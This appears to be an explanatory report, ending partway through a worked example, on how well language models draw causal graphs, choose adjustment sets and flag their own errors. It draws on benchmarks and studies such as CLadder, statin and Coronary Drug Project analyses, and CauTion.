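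DeepSeek-R1 mentioned rainfall in its chain of thought but left both rainfall and sunshine out of the graph. It kept arable land but connected it to cash crops, reasoning plausibly that farmers with less land would switch to them. It also added an arrow from flexible loans to cash crops. It found one of the four variables and none of the three arrows.

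## Can models use a causal graph to decide what to adjust for?

Adjusting for a variable means holding it fixed, for example by comparing only people of the same age. Researchers adjust when they can't run an experiment, and they can use a causal graph to choose the variables. They need knowledge of the subject to decide which variables and arrows belong in the graph, but not to apply the rule that picks variables from the finished graph. Given a correct graph, recent models apply this rule well in ordinary cases. In two health studies where models from 2024 had to supply the subject knowledge themselves, they left out important variables and could barely tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

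### The back-door rule

A back-door path from a treatment to an outcome is any path that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Such a path can make the two correlate even if the treatment does nothing. Under Judea Pearl's back-door rule, a set of variables is safe to adjust for if it meets two conditions:

- no variable in the set is an effect of the treatment, direct or indirect;
- the set blocks every back-door path, in the sense of d-separation.

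If Z is such a set, the effect of treatment X on outcome Y follows from ordinary data:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) · P(z), summed over all values z of Z.

The left side is the probability of Y if someone set X to the same value for everyone. The right side averages the probability of Y across the groups z, weighting each group by its share of the whole population.

A hypothetical drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. Older patients are more likely to take it and more likely to have a stroke. Taking the drug and having a stroke both lead to clinic visits. The causal graph has six arrows: age→drug, age→stroke, drug→blood pressure, blood pressure→stroke, drug→clinic visit and stroke→clinic visit.

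Suppose half of the patients are old, and 75% of old patients and 25% of young patients take the drug. The drug raises the chance of normal blood pressure from 25% to 75%. Young patients have a 4% risk of stroke with normal blood pressure and a 12% risk with high blood pressure. For old patients, each risk is 16 percentage points higher. Everyone who takes the drug or has a stroke visits the clinic afterward, as do 10% of the other patients.

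| Held fixed | Stroke risk with the drug | Stroke risk without it | What the drug seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 14% | cause strokes |
| Age | 14% | 18% | prevent some strokes (correct) |
| Age and blood pressure | 16% | 16% | nothing |
| Age and clinic visit (visitors only) | 14% | 65% | prevent most strokes |

Age is the variable to adjust for, because the only back-door path is drug←age→stroke. The drug lowers the risk of stroke from 10% to 6% among young patients and from 26% to 22% among old ones. The two groups are equally large, so the adjustment formula gives a risk of (6 + 22) / 2 = 14% with the drug and (10 + 26) / 2 = 18% without it. The raw figures show a higher risk with the drug because most of the people taking it are old.

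Blood pressure is a mediator, because the drug works only by lowering it. Among patients of the same age and blood pressure, the drug makes no difference, so an analyst who adjusted for both would wrongly conclude that the drug doesn't work.

The clinic visit is a common effect. Of 100 young patients who don't take the drug, 10 have a stroke and visit the clinic, and 9 of the other 90 also visit. So 10 of these 19 visitors (53%) have had a stroke, compared with 6% of young visitors who take the drug. Among old visitors, the figures are 78% and 22%. The last row of the table averages the two age groups.

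The first condition of the rule excludes both blood pressure and clinic visits, because both are effects of the drug. Other graphs are harder to judge by eye. *Causal Effect Identification via Multi-Step Prompting* (Numan, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, reproduces one of Pearl's examples, where one variable is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, but also a common effect of two earlier variables. Leaving it out keeps one back-door path open, but holding it fixed opens a second, so the analyst has to hold it fixed together with another variable on the second path.

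### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, from 2023, is among the most widely used tests of this kind of reasoning. Zhijing Jin, the lead author of Corr2Cause, built it with colleagues. A program picks a causal graph and a set of probabilities, then turns them into a short text with a yes-or-no question. The ten kinds of question cover average effects, back-door adjustment, common effects and what would have happened to someone under a different treatment. The first models tested scored only slightly better than chance, and Jin's team warned that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes.

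Scores have risen steadily since then. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the same program and found that current reasoning models regularly get more than 90% right. But they argue that these scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning, because the program's questions contain patterns that reveal the answers.

For example, many questions about average effects list two probabilities and ask whether the treatment would increase the outcome. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time, even when the question lists seven numbers. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) point out in *CausalDS* that CLadder's questions supply the probabilities needed for the calculation. If a question about the stroke drug listed the risks for young and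 old patients separately, a model would not have to decide to hold age fixed, which is the decision that an analyst finds hard.

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the text. It got 87% right, about as many as current language models. They also fine-tuned four open models that had probably not seen CLadder before. The models' accuracy started between 52% and 64%, and all four passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

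Next, Clarke and colleagues deleted the background and the description of the graph from the questions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they instead deleted some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned the program's patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. General knowledge could also explain part of the result, since a model can often guess the effect of a familiar treatment. A model might also infer a missing graph from the remaining probabilities.

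Small changes to the text had large effects. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut GPT-5.2's accuracy on one question from 100% to about 0%, across 100 attempts. On a nearly identical question with different variables, the model was right only 8% of the time even before any words were deleted.

Finally, Clarke and colleagues gave leading models CounterBench, a similar test from another team. The models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance. This suggests that the skill doesn't transfer, though the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench after training only on CLadder. It's odd that strong models did so much worse than a simple classifier, and the question format may have contributed. These experiments leave open whether models can choose an adjustment set, but they show that a high score on CLadder is weak evidence that a model can.

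### Choosing an adjustment set from a given graph

Numan directly tested how models choose which variables to adjust for, using random graphs with four, six or eight variables. The variables had names such as X1 and X2, so general knowledge couldn't help. In each eight-variable graph, one variable was unobserved, so it couldn't be adjusted for.

Several sets can satisfy the back-door rule, so Numan defines a standard answer that contains every direct or indirect cause of the outcome, except the treatment and anything downstream of it. In the stroke example, the causes of a stroke are age, the drug and blood pressure. Removing the drug and blood pressure, which the drug affects, leaves age. F1 measures how closely the model's set matches the standard one. A separate figure gives the share of answers that were valid, whether or not they matched the standard.

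These are the results on eight-variable graphs for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, the reasoning model also known as DeepSeek-R1:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini: F1 | GPT-4o mini: valid | DeepSeek: F1 | DeepSeek: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.45 | 39% | 0.60 | 59% |
| With instructions | 0.55 | 51% | 0.67 | 60% |
| Instructions and a solved example | 0.50 | 44% | 0.62 | 57% |
| Three separate prompts | 0.83 | 81% | 0.90 | 92% |

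The better of two random baselines had an F1 of 0.21 and gave a valid answer 27% of the time. The F1 of 0.90 in Numan's abstract is DeepSeek's.

The best method uses three prompts, and a program passes each answer on to the next prompt. In the first, the model lists everything downstream of the treatment, everything upstream of the outcome, and the mediators, which are the variables in both lists. In the second, it lists everything downstream of the mediators. In the third, it removes the forbidden variables from the list of causes of the outcome.

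On eight-variable graphs, DeepSeek made all its mistakes in the first of the three steps, where its F1 was 0.90, so it had trouble following the arrows, not applying the rule afterwards. When a model did all three steps in one answer, it sometimes invented arrows or contradicted itself. In one case, it listed five variables downstream of the treatment, then replaced one with an unrelated variable when it used the list again. Storing the list outside the model prevents this kind of error.

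The second prompt, as printed in the thesis, wrongly leaves mediators off the list of forbidden variables, so a model that followed all three prompts exactly would adjust for blood pressure in the stroke example. The high scores suggest that Numan's program corrected for this. The thesis doesn't state how many graphs each score is based on. Graphs with eight variables are also small compared with those in published research, as the median in CausalGraphBench was 16.

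As with the PC algorithm, anyone who already has the graph can use ordinary software to decide what to adjust for. Numan calculated the correct answers with the rules of pcalg, a free statistics package that finds valid adjustment sets for any graph.

### When no adjustment works

An analyst has to recognise when no set of observed variables satisfies the back-door rule. Leban and colleagues tested twelve models on such cases, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Each problem describes a causal graph through a story, and many include simulated data that the model can analyse by writing code.

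All twelve models recovered the graphs from the stories almost perfectly, whereas the best F1 for recovering arrows from real research papers was 0.551, even when the models were given the variables' names. But the stories state the arrows much more fully than a typical paper does, because language models wrote each story from its graph and a second check compared the two.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it, so the back-door path irrigation←permeability→erosion stays open whatever the analyst holds fixed. The correct response is that the average effect of irrigation can't be identified, meaning even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't determine it.

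Economists call the subsidy an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. Leban and colleagues found that an instrument often led models to answer that the effect could be identified. Many economists would also use the subsidy, but they would add an assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every field. The test doesn't allow that assumption, so some of these errors reflect the test's strict standard more than a misreading of the graph.

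The table shows the percentage of decisions that six of the models got right on the harder of two exams. The first column covers questions about whether or how the data could identify the effect. The second covers questions that asked the model to estimate the effect, and the score mostly reflects whether the model declined to answer when the graph allowed no answer.

| Model | Asked about identification | Asked for the effect |
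|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.2 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 35.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.2 | 86.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 86.7 | 66.1 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that an effect was unidentifiable when asked about identification, but often gave a number when asked for an estimate. It is therefore better to ask such a model whether the graph permits an estimate before asking for one. DeepSeek and GLM 5.3 showed the opposite pattern on the easier exam, though that exam had only a few tasks of each kind.

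Models can also wrongly conclude that an effect can't be estimated. Suppose nobody had recorded age in the stroke example. The back-door path through age would stay open, but the data on blood pressure would still be enough to calculate the drug's effect. The drug raises the chance of normal blood pressure by 50 percentage points. Both among patients who take the drug and among those who don't, normal blood pressure lowers the risk of a stroke by 8 points. Multiplying 50% by 8 points gives a 4-point reduction in stroke risk, which is the correct effect. This method, called front-door adjustment, works because the drug affects stroke risk only through blood pressure, and age has no arrow to blood pressure.

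The hard exam had 30 tasks with graphs of this kind, and the average pass rate over the twelve models was 40.8%. GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 83.3%, but the small model Gemma 4 26B passed 4.2%. In many of the failures, the model refused to answer a question that had an answer. The average pass rate was about 95% on both exams when the graph had an ordinary common cause that the analyst could observe.

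### Statins and heart disease

In a real health study, the researcher has to supply the graph. In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, Aziz and Brookhart (2025) asked GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to draw one for a hypothetical study of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease. They chose a heavily researched subject so that the models' training data would include a lot about it.

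Aziz and Brookhart gave GPT-4o four kinds of prompt: the task alone, the task with a published graph as an example, step-by-step instructions from a tutorial, and a request to reason step by step. They gave o1 only the first kind. They ran each combination three times, producing 15 graphs, and checked the graphs for seven factors from a standard score that predicts cardiovascular risk: age, sex, race, cholesterol, high blood pressure, diabetes and smoking.

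| Model and prompt | Factors missing, apart from race | Sources offered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, task only | sex in one graph | 9, all in one run |
| GPT-4o, example graph | cholesterol in two | 31, of which 6 didn't exist |
| GPT-4o, instructions | cholesterol in one, sex in one | none |
| GPT-4o, step by step | none | none |
| o1, task only | cholesterol in all three | in every run, some invented |

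Fourteen of the models' 15 graphs followed the convention that causal graphs have no loops. Some of the graphs included plausible longer chains, such as one from income through diet and cholesterol to heart disease. Seven graphs contained six of the seven factors, and the other eight contained five.

All 15 graphs left out race. Aziz and Brookhart warn that this would probably bias a study, because cardiovascular health in the United States differs considerably between racial groups. The risk score they used as a benchmark doesn't quite establish this, since it lists predictors of the disease, and a common cause must also affect who takes statins. If race influenced statin use only through income, for example, a researcher whose graph included income could block that path by adjusting for it. The omission is still worrying because it was systematic. A researcher who reran the prompt or switched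 from GPT-4o to o1 would have had no sign that anything was missing.

Cholesterol is missing from only six graphs, but leaving it out may cause a larger error. Doctors prescribe statins to people with high cholesterol, who are already at greater risk of heart disease. A study that didn't adjust for cholesterol would make statins look less effective than they are, just as the raw figures made the stroke drug look harmful.

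The one graph with a loop also involved cholesterol, with arrows running both ways between it and statins. Both arrows are correct, but they apply at different times. The analyst should adjust for cholesterol before treatment, which is a common cause, but not for cholesterol after treatment, which is a mediator. A graph with a single variable called "cholesterol" can't show this distinction, and someone who followed it could easily adjust for the wrong measurement.

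The references the models cited were little help in checking the graphs. In one run with an example graph, four of GPT-4o's ten references didn't exist, and two of the remaining six had a wrong name, year or title. In one of o1's runs, one of the six references didn't exist and three had errors. Aziz and Brookhart judged relevance from titles and abstracts, so even a reference they judged relevant may not support the arrow it was cited for. They conclude that these models could help with brainstorming but can't replace an expert.

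### Confounders in the Coronary Drug Project

A graph can contain all the familiar risk factors and still have too many variables. *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) tested whether models can tell confounders from other variables in a case where experts had already published lists.

The Coronary Drug Project was a large trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack. In the placebo group, the death rate was 13.1 percentage points lower among men who took their pills as instructed than among those who didn't. The true effect of taking a pill with no drug in it should be close to zero, so other differences between the men must explain most of this gap. Adjusting for a list of variables published in 1980 reduced the gap only to 9.4 points, while later analyses with better variables and methods reduced it to 2.5. This makes the trial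 a rare real case in which a poor adjustment can be detected, because it leaves a large gap.

Huntington-Klein and Murray asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview about 172 variables, 60 of which no expert list had included. The direct version of the question described the study and asked whether a variable was a confounder. The indirect version asked separately whether the variable affected pill-taking and whether it affected mortality. The figures are the percentages of all 172 variables that each model classed as confounders:

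| Model | Direct question | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9 | 81.9 |
| o1-preview | 58.7 | 93.6 |

The indirect method produced so many confounders partly because it accepted variables that, according to the model's answers, were correlated with pill-taking and mortality but had no causal effect on either.

A model that answers yes to nearly every question will agree with the experts about true confounders but also accept most other variables. With the indirect questions, Claude accepted 80–86% of the variables that experts selected and 65–74% of those they rejected. If a variable initially had a 50% chance of being a confounder, a "yes" from Claude would raise that chance only to between 52% and 57%.

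When asked the direct question, the models accepted most of the 1980 list. But only GPT-4o accepted at least half of the variables that experts added in 2016, and all three models were more likely to accept variables that experts had removed in 2024 than ones they had added, which Huntington-Klein and Murray find odd. GPT-4o and Claude may have been repeating an outdated list. All the removed variables, such as heart rate and diastolic blood pressure, come from the 1980 list, and both models could name many of the 1980 study's confounders when asked, so their training data evidently covered it.

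Most of the variables added in 2016 were later measurements of things that the first list had recorded only at the start of the trial, such as the use of heart medicines. The experts presumably included them because patients decide repeatedly whether to keep taking their pills. But the prompt described a single decision to take the drug. A measurement made after that decision could be an effect of it, in which case the back-door rule would forbid adjusting for the measurement. Some of the models' "wrong" answers may therefore have been reasonable for the question as written.

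Some answers also changed when the meaning of the question did not. Huntington-Klein and Murray sorted variables by whether ten repetitions of a prompt produced "confounder" always, sometimes or never. Moving "Not sure" from the end of the list of options to the beginning changed the classification for 36.7% of the variables with Claude and 65.7% with GPT-4o. For 16.3% of the variables, GPT-4o switched between always and never. Repeating an identical prompt also changed some answers. GPT-4o gave the same verdict all ten times for 63.4% of the variables with the direct question, but only 40.1% with the indirect ones.

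With the indirect questions, the reported classification of every variable was the same whether or not the model reasoned before answering. That is very unlikely for GPT-4o, because its answers varied so much from one repetition to the next. The analysis may have used the same set of answers twice.

Huntington-Klein and Murray caution that they can't prove that the experts are right whenever a model disagrees with them. The experts revised their own lists twice, and Murray helped to write one of those lists. A model could in principle have noticed a confounder that the experts overlooked, but it should then give the same answer when the options appear in a different order. The models' answers changed with the order, which makes this explanation less likely.

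### A correct rule on an incomplete graph

These health studies used models from 2024, while the best results on given graphs come from models released in 2026. Newer models may know more about which variables matter. Huntington-Klein and Murray designed their code so that others could repeat the test, but until someone does so with newer models, the results can't show how large the gap between the two skills is today.

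The skills also differ in how easily someone can check them. Software can confirm that an adjustment set is valid for a given graph, but it cannot detect that the graph lacks a variable. If a model left age out of the stroke graph, no back-door path would remain. The model would correctly conclude from that graph that no adjustment was needed, and the software would confirm it. The analyst would then compare 18% with 14% and conclude that the drug causes strokes.

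A surplus variable, such as eye colour drawn as a common cause, is often less harmful, because Peters and Bühlmann's result about false arrows applies to it. The result doesn't apply to reversed arrows. If a model drew blood pressure as a cause of taking the drug instead of an effect, this mediator would look like a common cause, and the back-door rule would require the analyst to hold it fixed.

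## Do confidence and consistency show which arrows are wrong?

Someone who gets a causal graph from a language model has to decide which arrows to check first. Low stated confidence in an arrow, or an arrow that changes when the model is asked again, could point to an error. In the tests so far, stated confidence has been a poor guide to which arrows are wrong, and consistency has been only somewhat better.

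### Too many arrows, most of them stated with confidence

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* asked 12 open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs. Recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph, so the models usually drew too many arrows. Larger models did too. On the medical graph Hepar2, the five largest averaged 0.593 for recall and 0.086 for precision, so more than nine in ten of their arrows were false.

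Some kinds of false arrow were more common than others:

| Pair of variables in the reference graph | Models drew a false arrow | Share of these false arrows with stated confidence of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| First causes second only indirectly | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Second directly causes first | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Any other pair without an arrow | 28.2% | – |

The models were most likely to make mistakes on indirect causes, where they drew an arrow straight from the cause to the effect and skipped the mediator. These prompts asked specifically about direct causes, so the loose wording found in some earlier tests can't explain the errors.

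Shortcuts may still be a minority of all false arrows, because most pairs of variables have no causal link in either direction. The original Asia graph has 10 ordered pairs with only an indirect link, 8 that reverse a true arrow and 30 others without an arrow. At the rates in the table, a model would draw about four shortcuts, three reversed arrows and eight other false arrows.

The rate for reversed arrows is surprisingly high, given that Kitson and Constantinou found that only 7% of false arrows were reversed. Here the models judged each direction in a separate question and could accept both. That explains only part of the high rate, because the errors persisted when a single question offered both directions and "no arrow".

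Deleting every arrow with a stated confidence below 80% would have removed only about a fifth of the shortcuts and 15% of the reversed arrows. The probability that the model internally assigned to "yes" rather than "no" was often close to 100% whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement across the five prompts, or across several models, matched correctness better on average, but its advantage over the other measures wasn't statistically significant.

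### Letting a model be uncertain

A model that must answer yes or no can't express doubt. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models two questions about each ordered pair of variables: how likely it is that the first directly causes the second, and how likely it is that it doesn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1 but often don't. For example, a model might give 0.8 for the arrow and 0.75 against it. Patel and colleagues count contradictory or borderline answers as a third verdict, "uncertain".

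They also adapted precision and recall to include this verdict:

adjusted precision = TP / (TP + FP + α·UN)

adjusted recall = TP / (TP + FN + β·UE)

TP is the number of true arrows the model drew, FP the number of false arrows, and FN the number of true arrows it rejected. UN counts "uncertain" verdicts on pairs without an arrow, and UE counts them on true arrows. The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. Adjusted F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which simplifies to:

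adjusted F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN + α·UN + β·UE)

An "uncertain" verdict on a pair without an arrow therefore carries α times the penalty for a false arrow, and one on a true arrow carries β times the penalty for a missing arrow.

The paper contradicts itself about what the weights do. A table in it describes α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 as a conservative setting that favours abstaining, while the text states that making α larger than β favours drawing arrows. The formula can settle this. Suppose a graph has eight true arrows. A model draws six of them and two false ones, and rejects one true arrow. It has doubts about five more pairs, only one of which has an arrow. Its adjusted F1 depends on how it handles those five:

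| Answer on the five doubtful pairs | α = 0, β = 0 | α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | α = 0.2, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncertain" | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Arrow for all five | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| No arrow for any | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Drawing all five arrows scores better than abstaining when α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, but worse when the weights are swapped. The text is therefore right and the table's labels are reversed, provided that more of the doubtful pairs lack an arrow than have one. This is normally true because most pairs have no arrow.

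Raising either weight can only make the formula's denominator larger, so it can't raise any model's score. This also explains why every model scored highest when both weights were zero, a result that Patel and colleagues present as evidence that models look better when a test ignores uncertainty. With both weights at zero, a model could score a perfect 1.00 by drawing one correct arrow and answering "uncertain" to everything else.

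At the maximum weights, the score fell by about 0.29 for GPT-4o and by 0.44 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Patel and colleagues conclude that models often seem more capable than they are because they guess. The drops are evidence against this, because a model that always guessed would have no "uncertain" verdicts and its score wouldn't change with the weights. They show instead that these two models often gave contradictory or borderline answers. Testing whether such answers point to errors would require forcing a decision on those pairs and counting how many were wrong, a count that Patel and colleagues don't report.

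Their other results fit the pattern of too many arrows. Most of the six models had higher recall than precision. Several of the weaker ones drew an arrow from smoking to dyspnoea (shortness of breath), skipping the disease between them, even though the link was indirect according to the variable descriptions. GPT-5.2 scored close to 1.00 on every measure, with DeepSeek-R1 close behind. Patel and colleagues credit GPT-5.2's score partly to its willingness to abstain in ambiguous cases. But they used weights of 0.5 for this comparison, so each abstention would have lowered the score, and GPT-5.2 could have abstained only rarely.

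Better descriptions of the variables raised the scores, especially for the smaller of two related models. GPT-4.1-mini's adjusted F1 rose from 0.293 with names alone to 0.842 with the richest descriptions, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.706 to 0.824. The richest descriptions included explicit causal hints from which a reader could work out part of the graph, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini had become better at judging causes. It does suggest that when people write their own descriptions, the model may turn their assumptions into arrows that look like independent support.

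All of these results come from the eight-variable Asia graph, so the stress test provides no evidence about larger graphs, where false arrows are a bigger problem. Some models can also reproduce the Asia graph from memory. Memory and the hints may have contributed to GPT-5.2's near-perfect score.

### Arrows that appear in every run

Repeating a question is an easy way to test consistency. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, gave a model all the variables at once and asked it to list the arrows that the graph must contain and those that it can't contain. They asked five times and kept only the statements that appeared in all five answers.

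They tested this rule on 54 new graphs with up to 15 variables. A program generated random graph shapes and filled them with concepts from CauseNet, the database of causal claims from the web, so no model could have memorised a whole graph. The rule worked much better for one model than for the other:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous statements, all graphs | 476 | 129 |
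| Graphs with at least one unanimous statement | 53 | 43 |
| Share of sets with an F1 of zero | 1.9% | 33.3% |
| Share of high-quality sets | 13.0% | 3.7% |

The shares with an F1 of zero correspond to 1 of the 54 graphs for Gemini and 18 for GPT-5-mini, so they appear to include graphs with no unanimous statements. GPT-5-mini had 11 of those, which leaves about seven graphs where all five runs agreed on something and none of it was correct. Gemini had one, and it was Gemini's only zero. Five matching answers were therefore weaker evidence of correctness from GPT-5-mini than from Gemini, but a user who saw only the answers couldn't have known this.

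For Gemini, Li and Russo also compared the unanimous statements with those from single runs. These averages leave out the cases where a list was empty:

| Statements | Precision, single run | Precision, unanimous | Recall, single run | Recall, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required arrows, names only | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Required arrows, with descriptions | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
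| Forbidden arrows, names only | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Forbidden arrows, with descriptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

When the model had descriptions, 46% of the arrows it required in all five runs were absent from the reference graph. Some of these arrows may be defensible, because the model was instructed to consider indirect causes as well as direct ones, and CauseNet may lack some real links. Even so, consistency across all five runs is far from proof that an arrow belongs in the graph.

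Gemini was much more reliable about which arrows to rule out. This is partly because most possible arrows are absent. In a graph with 10 variables and 15 arrows, 75 of the 90 possible arrows are absent, so ruling one out at random would be right 83% of the time. Gemini's precision of 0.95 or more is still clearly better than that.

Unanimous mistakes can also damage a graph inferred from data. Li and Russo's program accepted a required arrow unless the data had already ruled out any line between the two variables. If the arrow conflicted with other statistical evidence, the program discarded some of that evidence. Adding poor statements from the model to good statistical evidence lowered the final F1 by 0.122 on average. Good statements improved the graph regardless of the quality of the statistical evidence.

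### Testing the model before trusting it

CauTion, the method that Peng and colleagues propose, measures how reliable a model is on the subject at hand before using its answers. It needs data on the variables, and it works in five steps:

1. Three statistical algorithms, including PC and GES, each infer a graph from the data. CauTion accepts their answer for every pair on which all three agree.
2. It asks the language model about up to 30 of these agreed pairs and treats the algorithms' answer as correct. It scores the model separately on whether an arrow exists and which way it points. It also estimates each algorithm's accuracy by comparing it with the others.
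3. It converts these accuracies into a trust weight for the model.
4. It adds the model's vote to the algorithms' votes on the disputed pairs, but only asks the model when its answer could change the outcome.
5. If the finished graph contains a loop, the model can choose uncertain arrows to reverse or remove. A program breaks any loop that remains.

If m is the model's accuracy and s is the algorithms' accuracy, the trust weight is

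w = (m − 0.5)³ / [(m − 0.5)³ + (s − 0.5)³]

An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, so it gets no weight. Cubing magnifies small differences in accuracy. Suppose the algorithms have an accuracy of 0.9, and two of the three, equally weighted, find a link that the third doesn't. If the model's accuracy is 0.8, its weight is 0.30. When it answers that no link exists, support for the link falls to 0.70 × 2/3 = 0.47, just under half, and CauTion leaves the link out. If the model's accuracy is 0.7, its weight is 0.11. Support would then be at least 0.59 whatever the model answered, so CauTion doesn't query it.

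To check an arrow's direction, CauTion asks the model each question twice, with the variables in opposite orders, and ignores the answers if they conflict. This guards against order effects like the one that changed GPT-4o's answers about confounders.

The table compares CauTion, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GES alone. A lower structural Hamming distance (SHD) is better.

| Graph | Pairs of variables | Disputed pairs | Agreed pairs that were correct | SHD, GES alone | SHD, CauTion |
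|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 351 | 26 | 97.8% | 22 | 13 |
| Water | 496 | 31 | 92.7% | 47 | 39 |
| Alarm | 666 | 23 | 99.8% | 8 | 5 |
| Barley | 1,128 | 70 | 98.2% | 54 | 43 |
| Win95pts | 2,850 | 96 | 99.6% | 40 | 28 |

On Win95pts, the next-best method that used a language model had an SHD of 69. CauTion also did well on the new airport graph, with an SHD of 2, compared with 5 from asking Claude a single question. Its results varied little across six language models, some of them weak, as expected from a method that gives weak models little weight.

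Part of the gain comes from combining the three algorithms. A majority vote among them, without the language model, also beat the individual algorithms. CauTion did better still, but letting the model decide every disputed pair was worse than the majority vote on Alarm and Win95pts, so the trust weight is useful.

That last result also casts doubt on an assumption behind the weight, that the model knows the agreed and disputed pairs equally well. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the model's reliability on disputed pairs seems to be overestimated. Disputed pairs may be harder. The test is also short, so luck can change the weight a lot. If a model gets 80% of 30 questions right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Against algorithms with an accuracy of 0.8, a model that scores 0.7 gets a weight of 0.23, and one that scores 0.9 gets 0.70.

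A better SHD doesn't guarantee better conclusions about effects, either. On Win95pts, the structural intervention distance, which counts wrongly inferred effects, was about 343 for CauTion and between 179 and 230 for GES. The GES figure is a range because GES leaves the direction of some arrows open. CauTion had fewer false arrows but found only 77% of the true ones, compared with 84% for GES, and missing arrows tend to harm effect estimates more than false ones do.

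### When the errors are shared

Agreement can filter out only mistakes that vary from one answer to the next, and repeated mistakes seem common, judging by Li and Russo's figures. With descriptions, a single run of Gemini found 52% of the true arrows. If every true arrow had an independent 52% chance of appearing in each run, only about 4% (0.52⁵) would have appeared in all five, but 29% did. The runs largely repeated the same choices, including false arrows, which is why unanimity raised precision only from 0.47 to 0.54.

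Asking a different model is a stronger test, but different models learn from much of the same text and can omit the same things. In the statin study, GPT-4o and o1 both omitted race.

Even very different methods can share errors. The three algorithms in CauTion search for a graph in different ways, but they all use the same data. On Water, they agreed on 465 pairs and were wrong about roughly 34 of them. CauTion's final graph had an SHD of 39, so most of its errors probably came from pairs on which the algorithms agreed. Its precision and recall imply about 37 missing arrows and only three false ones, so nearly all the shared errors must have been arrows that no algorithm found. Claude might have identified some of them, but CauTion did not have it vote on pairs on which the algorithms agreed.

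## What can a non-expert check in a causal diagram drawn by an AI?

Asking a language model how confident it is, or asking it the same question repeatedly, misses many errors, so the user has to check the causal graph itself. A careful non-expert can find loops, unsupported conclusions and arrows without evidence. Missing variables and arrows are much harder to find, because most of these checks cover only what is in the graph.

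### Which errors need an expert?

| Error | Who or what can catch it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A loop | software | following the arrows |
| A conclusion the graph doesn't support | software | applying the back-door rule |
| An effect that comes before its cause | a careful layperson | comparing dates |
| An arrow without evidence | a careful layperson | looking up the cited source |
| A missing arrow that the data contradict | software with data | testing the implied independencies |
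| An arrow reversed within the equivalence class | a layperson if dates settle it, otherwise an expert | knowing what comes first or how the process works |
| A plausible false arrow, a missing variable, or a missing arrow that the data don't reveal | an expert | knowing the field |

Free programs such as DAGitty can do the checks in the first two rows. According to Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, such programs fully automate the back-door rule, however complex the graph. The user enters the arrows, the treatment and the outcome, and the program lists which variables to hold fixed. A non-expert can then compare that list with the model's advice.

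A non-expert can check some arrows using dates alone. Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, point out that timing often shows where an arrow is plausible and where it is impossible, because a cause must come before its effect. The reader needs to know when each variable was measured, which a label such as "cholesterol" doesn't show.

A non-expert can catch invented references by looking up the sources, and some of those GPT-4o gave for its statin graphs were invented. But the graphs that models drew from research papers showed that a real source is weak evidence that an arrow belongs in the graph.

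Data can test a causal graph only where the graph leaves out arrows. If every pair of variables has an arrow between them, the graph implies no independencies, so no correlation can contradict it. Extra arrows therefore make a graph harder to refute.

### Checking a graph about insulation and asthma

Suppose a housing charity asks a model whether insulating homes reduces asthma attacks in children. The model draws an invented graph with six variables and seven arrows:

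- income→insulation
- income→damp
- income→parental smoking
- insulation→damp
- damp→asthma attacks
- parental smoking→asthma attacks
- asthma attacks→missed school days

The AI advises the charity to compare families with the same income and level of damp. Someone at the charity who knows little about housing or medicine then runs five checks.

1. **Loops.** No chain of arrows leads back to its start.
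2. **Dates.** Builders fitted the insulation in summer, and the damp, the asthma attacks and the missed school days all date from the following winter. Income and smoking habits date from before the winter too, so no arrow runs backwards in time.
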